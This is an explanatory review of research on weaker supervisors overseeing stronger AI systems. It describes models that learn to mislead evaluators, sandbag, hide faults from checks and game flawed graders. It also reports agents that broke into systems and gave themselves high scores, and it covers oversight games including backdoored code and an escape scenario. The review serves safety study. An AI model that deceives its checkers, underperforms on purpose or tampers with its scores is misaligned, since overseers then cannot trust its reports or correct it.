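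The reader who had suggested refusing whatever the supervisor doesn't understand was not convinced that this was a separate problem. He guessed that the system's advantage came from a kind of memory, because training had incorporated information from all its past data while the supervisor had to start from the same state each time. If so, giving her the training data might solve the problem. Christiano agreed that access to the data is one reason to think the problem may be solvable, but he saw no guarantee that she would learn as much from it. A system trained on a million crash reports might become good at predicting which patches will cause a crash, while the supervisor could read the same reports for years without finding the pattern it uses.

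The reader also returned to Christiano's objection that a supervisor can be fooled if she accepts an action because it seems to work, as with the unexplained change to the waiting time. He replied that people run this risk without any AI. An administrator with an unreliable attack detector might try several settings and keep the one that produces no alarms, even though it only stops the detector from noticing attacks.

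That is true, but the administrator tries perhaps a dozen settings. Training can test millions of variations, so it is more likely to find one that prevents detection without stopping any attacks.

The reader also worried about how much the supervisor would have to understand. If she had to follow everything inside the model, nudging it during training would amount to programming it by hand, and she would have little hope of keeping up with developers who didn't bother. Christiano answered that she needs to know only the facts the model knows, which is less than understanding everything it does. He compared this to linear regression, which fits a straight line or a similar simple formula to data. The fitted formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, but running the regression is much easier than choosing the formula's numbers by hand.

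The comparison shows that a useful procedure doesn't always give a model private knowledge. It is less reassuring about a large neural network, which may have learned many facts that nobody has identified. *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define what the supervisor would need, using the term "ascription universality" for a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A team of people with AI assistants might have this property with respect to the systems it supervises. That depends on whether large enough teams can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are beyond human understanding. The definition gives researchers a goal, but it doesn't include a method for the supervisor to obtain what the system knows.

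### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report what it knows. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after various actions, and a planning program that searches for actions whose predicted sensor readings people like.

Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures looked good whatever was really happening. To predict the pictures correctly, the model has to account for the tampering, so in a sense it knows about it. But the people choosing between plans see only the predicted pictures. They would want to ask the model whether anyone had tampered with the cameras and get an honest answer.

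If a model is trained to answer questions using cases where people already know the right answers, at least two strategies would do equally well in training. The model could report what it knows, or it could predict what a person would conclude from the pictures. Both strategies give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so adding more cases of that sort would not separate them. Their answers differ when the cameras deceive people, which is when the honest answer matters.

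A similar ambiguity arises with the mail program. Suppose the supervisor trains the system to answer "Does this patch expose anyone's mail?" using old patches that engineers have examined. The system might learn to answer truthfully, or it might learn to say what an engineer would find. An engineer would find nothing wrong with the shared cache, so a system that had learned to do the second would answer "no" even though it had discovered the fault.

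Before the ARC report, Christiano had considered a system that gives true answers only in the cases people can check. He thought it would probably not be catastrophic unless it also worked to push events in a dangerous direction. In the camera example, the planning program could push events that way, because it searches for plans that receive favourable answers and may find ones that people can't check.

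ARC has since devoted much of its work to a mathematical account of how neural networks produce their outputs. It hopes such an account could show when a model makes a normal-looking prediction for an unusual reason. For example, a model would normally output a picture of an undisturbed room because it predicts that nothing will happen there. If it output the same picture because it predicted that someone would replace the camera feed, that could trigger a warning. The general problem was still open in 2025.

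In 2025, researchers studied a narrower version of this problem. They trained language models to know a particular secret and not to reveal it, then tried to extract it by questioning the models or examining their internal activity. Some attempts succeeded, but the researchers had planted the secret, so they could recognise it when it appeared. If the supervisor asks about the shared cache and the system answers "no", she has no known answer to compare it with.

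## Training a system against a weaker check

A developer without known answers can still use a check to score the system's work and train the system on those scores. But each round of training changes the mix of patches the system produces, so faults the check misses can become more common.

Suppose the gate that accepts 95% of good patches and 10% of bad ones has reviewers who always miss one particular fault, such as the shared cache, but catch all others. At first, 90% of the system's patches are good, 9% have visible faults and 1% have the hidden one. In a simplified model of training, each round scales the share of each kind of patch in proportion to how often that kind passes.

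| Rounds of training | Good patches | Patches with the hidden fault | Accepted by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 87% |
| 1 | 99% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 50 | 87% | 13% | 96% |
| 100 | 35% | 65% | 98% |
| 150 | 4% | 96% | 99.8% |

The first round helps because it removes the patches with visible faults. After that, the share of good patches slowly falls, because the reviewers wrongly reject 5% of them but never reject a patch with the hidden fault. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the system was steadily improving.

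The hidden fault can become common even if it is very rare at the start. If one patch in a hundred has it at the start, half of all patches have it after about 88 rounds. If only one in a million has it, this takes about 267 rounds. In the second case, the supervisor could test the gate on thousands of patches beforehand without seeing a single example, and reasonably conclude that the gate was good.

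Real training is more complicated, because a model that learns from one patch also changes how it writes others, and developers can stop early or improve the check partway through. Experiments with language models still show the same rise and fall.

### The over-optimization curve

Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation against a score makes the true results worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it with versions of GPT-3. Because buying enough human judgements would have cost too much, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge, and its scores counted as the truth. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, then optimised the system's answers against those predictions.

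They did this either by best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell as the answers moved away from those the system had originally given. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let d be the square root of the KL between the optimised answers and the original ones. The true score, counted from its starting level, followed

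R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

for reinforcement learning. The constant α reflects how much the true score gains at first, and β how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back at zero when d = 5. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a d of about 2.4. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to that point, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000 answers.

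Part of the shortfall is due to chance. If the reward model's score equals the true value plus random noise, the highest-scoring answer is likely to be one whose score was raised by the noise. When the true values and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in true value. But the true value still rises with the score, so noise of this kind can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training examples, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

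A better check delays the problem. Larger reward models had a lower β, and training reward models on more comparisons led to higher true scores. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the system mattered less. Systems with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same KL, and the reward model overrated both by about the same amount.

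This is limited evidence that a wider capability gap doesn't make over-optimization worse, because the team compared only two sizes of system, and neither was powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that are.

Later researchers have mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a system directly on people's preferences, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization.

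Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their mathematical model, the true values of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average gain can't exceed

σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds what the data can support, allowing more doesn't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimization. The logarithm also means that extra data helps slowly. Even if p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, the gains followed the predicted pattern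 closely.

The judge was a model in both this experiment and the one from 2022, so neither could measure the difference between what people approve of and what they want.

### A supervisor who sees only part of what happened

That difference arises partly because people often see little of what an agent did. The supervisor may read its final message and a few lines of its log, and has to infer the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when developers train a system on judgements made this way.

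Let J be the average true value of the system's behaviour, and J_obs the average value the supervisor assigns to it from what she sees. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates the value, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training on her judgements pushes J_obs up. It can do this by raising J, as intended, but also by raising E⁺ or lowering E⁻. Compared with some reference behaviour, a system shows *deceptive inflation* if E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so that it scores better while misleading her more. It shows *overjustification* if E⁻ and J are both lower, so that it gives up real value to convince her that things are going well.

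Suppose the system installs updates to the mail program, and the supervisor sees only the messages on her screen. An update works 80% of the time, and a working update is worth 1. A failed update is worth 0 if she learns of the failure and can repair it, but −0.5 if she doesn't. A successful installation normally leaves the screen blank. She can't be sure what a blank screen means, so she scores it 0.75.

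| What the system does | True value (J) | Overestimate (E⁺) | Underestimate (E⁻) | Her score (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| installs normally and shows any errors | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| hides the error messages | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| prints a full report, at a cost of 0.1 in delay | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Hiding the errors is deceptive inflation, and printing the report is overjustification. She scores both above the normal installation, although both are worth less.

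The paper includes a theorem about the behaviour the supervisor scores highest. If that behaviour is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not also get her highest score, then the top-scoring behaviour must show at least one of the two failures compared with the best one. This follows from the equation. The top-scoring behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

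The theorem holds even if the supervisor is careful. If she learned that blank screens often hide failures, she could score them lower, but then she would also penalize an honest system whose successful installation left a blank screen. She would do better to get access to the error log.

### People misled by models trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how often training misleads real people, which the theorem doesn't show. The evaluators were paid, and earned more when they judged correctly. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages. Each answer argued for one of two options, and the evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

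The team trained the models using automatic imitations of human judgement. For the questions, one reward model imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and another was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, people in a pilot study usually tried two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded the models when a program passed the two easiest tests available.

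| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. When the reward model was trained on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators were wrong about which of two options was correct 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

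The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators devised, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading outputs from the models' internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws, but it did no better than chance on these models.

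The set-up probably made the effect larger than it would be with careful reviewers. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, and rewarding programs for passing two easy tests encourages unfinished ones. The models were also small and are now well out of date. Still, reviewers with a long queue of patches work under similar time pressure. What the models learned from an automatic imitation of human approval also worked on real evaluators, whose judgements they had never trained on.

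### Training a system that holds back

A different problem arises if a model deliberately underperforms, so that the supervisor never sees its best work. Researchers call this sandbagging. In 2026 Ryd and colleagues, from Redwood Research, Anthropic and other institutions, studied whether weaker supervisors could train this behaviour away. The Decoder reported their results in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

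One team trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time when instructed to. A second team tried to recover the model's real ability in olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming, using ten verified answers and two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The first team knew how the second would train the model and could prepare it accordingly.

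Reinforcement learning on the weaker models' scores failed almost every time. The model learned to write wrong answers that convinced its supervisor, so its scores rose without any gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning on the ten verified answers also failed, because it can only strengthen behaviour the model produces, and the model kept giving wrong answers.

Imitation worked better. Training the model to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85% to 94% of its full performance, while imitating Llama's answers recovered only 40% in mathematics. Imitating just the ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%.

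The most reliable method was to have the model imitate the weak supervisor's answers and then apply reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, this recovered 88% to 99% even with Llama as the supervisor. Imitation broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, so it began to try correct answers, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

This depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the researchers gave it that ability, recovery with Llama fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. A model that recognises training can answer correctly during training and sandbag afterwards. The researchers also induced the sandbagging artificially and used short tasks, so the method may work less well on an agent that spends hours on a patch.

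### Learning more than the supervisor knows

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) suggests why imitating a weaker model could bring back a stronger model's ability. A strong model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text, so the supervisor's labels mainly have to show which task she means, rather than teach the model how to do it.

To measure the effect, Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a weak one and calculated the performance gap recovered:

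PGR = (trained performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak labels, it has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the strong models almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. When the smallest model supervised the largest, the median recovery was about 25%. This rose to nearly 80% when the strong model was also rewarded for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels.

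Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the strong model could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Recovery was usually about 10%, and almost never above 20%, when the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. This is a poor result for output checking, because developers train systems against models that predict preferences.

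Weak-to-strong generalization is consistent with the over-optimization results. Burns and colleagues trained their models to imitate fixed labels, and did not then use those models as the reward for reinforcement learning. A strong model may treat scattered errors in its labels as noise, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for finding outputs that the checker wrongly scores highly.

A strong model trained to imitate a weaker supervisor can also learn the supervisor's systematic errors. If the supervisor approves every patch with a shared cache, the model can easily learn to do the same. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) acknowledges that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the models in its experiments imitated the errors of weaker models.

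In 2026 researchers were still looking for dependable ways to train a system against a weaker check. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a growing number of methods and cites a 2025 finding that strong models can satisfy a weak supervisor on requests the supervisor knows about and remain misaligned on others.

Their own proposal requires less of the weak model, which only has to comment on the strong model's answer so that the strong model can revise it. Given sixteen attempts at each task in one set of instructions, the strong model succeeded at least once on 78% of the tasks alone and 91% with comments. But it still reached 88% when the researchers reused comments that had made a correct answer worse, so much of the gain may come from the chance to revise. When Jin and colleagues used comments for training, they kept only those that led to correct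 answers, which a supervisor who can't recognise a correct answer couldn't do.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

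Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the incident in November, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026). The agents had discovered that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, and then that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They looked for information on how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week, they had taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and begun giving themselves high scores.

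The systems that Gao and colleagues trained in 2022 could influence a reward model only through the answers they submitted, whereas OpenAI's agents could investigate the scorer and tamper with the scores. Once a system can tamper with its scores, a high score may be no evidence that its work is good.

In the Hinton Lectures, Christiano argued that current training methods produce systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. According to the summary that opens the version he published with Wiblin, models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly, and none of the proposed fixes is dependable yet. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can, though he stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion.

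A simple calculation shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose honest work on a hard task scores 0.4 on average, while cheating scores 1 if the check misses it and −1 if the check catches it. A crude cheat that is caught half the time scores 0 on average, less than honest work. But a subtler cheat that is caught one time in ten averages 0.8, so if the system ever tries it, training will reinforce it. Raising the penalty to 10 would deter that cheat. It would not deter one that is caught one time in a hundred, which would still average 0.89.

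Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, compares the situation to whack-a-mole, because a more sophisticated cheat appears each time developers fix one. Infobae's *El lado oscuro del algoritmo* (2026), which is based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes him. The magazine was less alarmed than Christiano would be three months later. It thought that such behaviour was not dangerous for now and that a human researcher could still recognise faked work, though it expected this to become harder.

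An Anthropic study from August 2026 suggests that training against a flawed check may make a model misbehave only when its work is graded. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly flawed graded tasks, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes. The model cheated on other graded tasks, and it resorted to hacking in a simulation of the conditions that preceded the Hugging Face attack. When no grading was involved, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

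This is only partly reassuring for a supervisor, because checking an output is a form of grading. A system trained this way might behave well in ordinary conversation but still try to deceive her whenever it expects her to score its work.

thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with Christiano's warnings and remarks that, apart from the timing, he might have described much the same world in 2016. One difference is who would do the checking. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Those reviewers would have to judge systems that can disguise what they are doing.

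## How well weaker judges assess stronger models

Several research teams have measured how well one AI model judges another that has not been trained to get past it. This should be easier than judging a system that can disguise its behavior. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers, so the researchers can grade both models.

### Wrong answers from stronger models

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models judge one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions included 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 on general knowledge and reasoning. The judge received a problem and a worked solution, but no answer key. It wrote out its reasoning and labeled the solution correct or incorrect.

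One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, which outperformed the judge on hard problems. Both models' wrong answers were to the same problems, because the team used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

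Suppose this judge is used as a gate and accepts 95% of correct answers from either model. If the weaker model is right half the time, the check reduces the share of wrong answers from 50% to about 25% of those accepted. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time, the check reduces its share only from 20% to about 18%. The stronger model's accepted answers are still more often correct, mainly because it made fewer errors before the check.

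Iyengar calculated a similar rise in false acceptances with fixed tests. To find out why false acceptances rise, Zhou and colleagues had another model search 98,782 wrong answers for faults visible on the surface, such as a contradiction, a slip in arithmetic or a missing final answer. These faults became rarer as the answering models got stronger. A strong model was more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake. The equivalent in a patch would be a wrong assumption about which other programs use a function, followed by 300 lines that would be correct if the assumption were true.

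A better judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, weighting right and wrong answers equally, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answers came from strong models, filtering them with GPT-4o was not much more useful than filtering them with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points. Two judges that reasoned for longer caught more errors on easy problems, but they too caught fewer when the answering model was stronger.

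These limits arise partly because the judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39% of the time. A judge that redoes the work loses much of the advantage that checking an output is supposed to have.

### Judges from another model family

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tried a check in which the judge doesn't solve anything. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token of a text. The judge reads the question and the answer, and the researchers calculate how improbable it finds the answer's tokens. If the answer has T tokens and the judge gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

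exp(−(1/T) · Σ log pₜ).

The score is 2 if the judge gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 100 if it gives each one 1/100. Suppose a model is asked when the United States entered the Second World War and confidently answers "1942". If the judge puts most of its probability on "1941", the answer gets a high score, which signals a likely error.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect judge would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5.

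On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the judges averaged 0.73. The answering models' uncertainty about their answers, a common warning sign, reached only 0.60. It made almost no difference how much more accurate the judge was than the model it judged. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.90 when judging OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another developer, and 0.84 when judging a much smaller model from its own family.

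On TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing one, a stronger judge helped. Pairs with a large accuracy gap averaged 0.78, and pairs with a small gap averaged 0.59. When Qwen2.5-7B judged Mistral-7B, whose accuracy was within a percentage point of its own, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing. A wrong answer is unlikely to be surprising to a judge that hasn't learned the relevant fact. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gap had no clear effect, and the average score was only 0.62.

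Asking the judge whether an answer was correct scored 0.60 on GSM8K and hardly better than chance on the other tasks. Having the judge write its own answer and checking whether it matched the one being judged scored 0.90 on GSM8K. For sums, redoing the work was much more reliable than reading it, although it took more computation.

These results support using a different developer's model to review answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions. They provide less evidence about weaker supervisors, because the judge was at least as accurate as the answering model in every pair. Even a judge of the same size can be considerably more accurate. For example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly, while OLMo-7B answered 56%.

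### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge from another family is useful only if its errors are different. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' errors overlap. They started from an existing measure,

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to take account of which wrong option each model preferred and how strongly.

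They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 difficult exam questions, again without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

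Shared errors could plausibly cause the higher marks, because a judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading has no basis for marking that error wrong. But the study doesn't prove this. To do so, researchers would have to make a judge's errors less similar to another model's without making the judge worse.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar errors, even across developers. If this continues, a company that uses another developer's model to review its patches will get a less independent check over time. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models now well out of date, so the size of the effect in current code review is unknown.

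Differences between models also helped in training. In twelve pairs of small models, the stronger model gained more from the weaker one's labels on tasks where their errors overlapped less. The weaker model is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong, and how often this happens may partly explain why the results of weak-to-strong training vary so much between tasks.

### Oversight as a contest

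Someone planning to supervise future models also needs to know how oversight changes as both sides improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled it as a contest between a guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and an attacker, which tries to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the guard's rating is G and the attacker's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

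1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If the guard is 400 points behind, it is 1/11, or about 9%.

Each model had a guard rating and an attacker rating for each game, and a general rating from Chatbot Arena. The team assumed that a model's rating in a game is flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when greater ability no longer helps. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw.

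The team used four games. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the attacker's general rating is 400 points above the guard's.

| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, as the guard, picks one | judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
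| Mafia | five players try to identify a hidden opponent who is eliminating them | both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | the attacker hides a fault in a program that must still pass its tests | both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it | guards improve, attackers don't | 9.4% |

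The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from the fitted lines instead of measuring them in games. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest attackers won little more than half of the games actually played against the weakest guards. Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Guards were no less likely to spot a working backdoor when it came from a stronger model.

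That result need not conflict with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that stronger models' errors are harder to see, because the two experiments concern different kinds of fault. Zhou and colleagues studied unintended mistakes, whereas the backdoors were deliberate and often obvious to a person. A model that makes subtler mistakes as it improves doesn't necessarily get better at hiding a fault on request.

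### A chain of supervisors

The rates in the table are also based on the assumption that the guard has help. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one. Oversight succeeds only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the steps' chances of success and looked for the number of steps that made overall success most likely.

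For example, suppose the system is 800 points above the supervisor in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as a guard and one point to its rating as an attacker. Suppose also that guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable attackers.

| Number of steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
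| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier, but each added step is another chance to fail. In this example, four steps work best, and oversight still fails two times out of three. Without the guards' 400-point advantage, intermediate models wouldn't help. The chance of success would be about 1% with one step and 0.8% with two.

Engels and colleagues assume in their calculation that success at one step produces a model that can be fully trusted at the next, and that the steps are independent. They acknowledge that real steps may affect one another, so errors might accumulate or partly cancel out. They also extend the straight lines without allowing for levelling off.

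Games with known winners are useful for comparing forms of oversight because researchers can change the ability of one side at a time and see who benefits. A developer could look for arrangements that favour guards from the start and favour them more as models improve. But the supervisor can't learn from these games how likely she is to find a fault in the patch to the mail program.

The attackers behaved badly because the researchers told them to, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. In Wargames, another model narrated events and decided who had won. The backdoors were in short programs for competition problems, with the comments removed, whereas a fault in the mail program may depend on several files. But the supervisor can run the patch, ask a colleague or take another day, which the guards couldn't do. Most faulty patches are also probably honest mistakes. The 10%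 for Backdoor Code could therefore be too high or too low for her.

### How many true labels a judge can save

Besides assessing single answers, a developer may want to know how often a system is right overall, to compare it with an earlier version. Experts can provide true labels, but having them mark every answer is expensive. The developer might instead have a cheap but biased AI judge mark every answer, have experts mark a small random sample, and use the difference between the two on that sample to correct the judge's average.

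Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model. This limit holds for any unbiased method of correcting the verdicts, however many the judge supplies.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. A judge whose verdicts are also right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes. In the best case for the developer, the judge's only mistakes are to reject right answers. It then accepts 800 answers, all of them right, and rejects 200, half of which are wrong.

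Experts who knew this pattern would learn nothing from checking the 800 accepted answers, but each of the 200 rejected answers would still have even odds of being right. Statisticians measure this uncertainty by the variance, which is b(1 − b) for an answer that is right with probability b. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per answer. With the judge, it is 0 for 80% of the answers and 0.25 for the other 20%, or 0.05 on average. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the developer needs only 0.05/0.09, or about 56%, as many labels with the judge as without it.

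The saving is smaller if the judge makes the same number of mistakes in a less convenient way. The table shows how many expert labels the developer would need to estimate the model's accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| 100 false rejections | about 480 |
| 90 false rejections and 10 false acceptances | about 530 |
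| 100 false acceptances | about 860 |
| (no judge) | about 860 |

The judge in the third row accepts everything, so it is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues found that judges are more likely to accept mistakes made by stronger models. As the system improves, a judge's errors may therefore shift towards false acceptances, as in this row, even if it agrees with the experts as often as before.

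In general, the number of labels needed falls by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under the conditions of their theorem. In the best case above, ρ² is 0.44. If the judge and the model were both right 99% of the time, ρ² could reach 0.495, which would almost halve the number of labels.

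The team used real answers to MMLU and experts' comparisons of chatbots to calculate the largest possible saving in labels. It was nearly always less than half, and often much less. The exceptions came when leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, which was far weaker. This is consistent with the theorem, because a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model can save more. A judge that makes half as many mistakes might reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter.

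The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If a program can check every answer exactly, as with Freivalds' test for matrices, the developer doesn't need experts. The theorem also concerns the estimate of an average, so a judge that saves few labels may still stop some harmful patches when used to screen them.

### Rankings and corrections

Without any correction, a weaker judge can rank better models below worse ones. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 others, so its true score is 85. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 others, so its true score is 95. If the judge marks the models by comparing their answers with its own, A scores 95, because it agrees with the judge on the 80 questions they both got right and the 15 they both got wrong. B scores only 85, because it disagrees with the judge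 on the 15 questions that B got right and the judge got wrong.

Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the better models correctly answer every question the judge does. Real models don't always meet this condition. Llama-3-70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but when it judged the ten best models on that benchmark, its ranking was badly distorted, though not fully reversed.

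*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) tries to get more out of a judge by building its rates of correct and false acceptance, specified in advance, into the estimate. These rates can differ between kinds of output. The method requires knowing them reasonably well, but they can also vary widely between answering models, as they did for Qwen2.5-72B.

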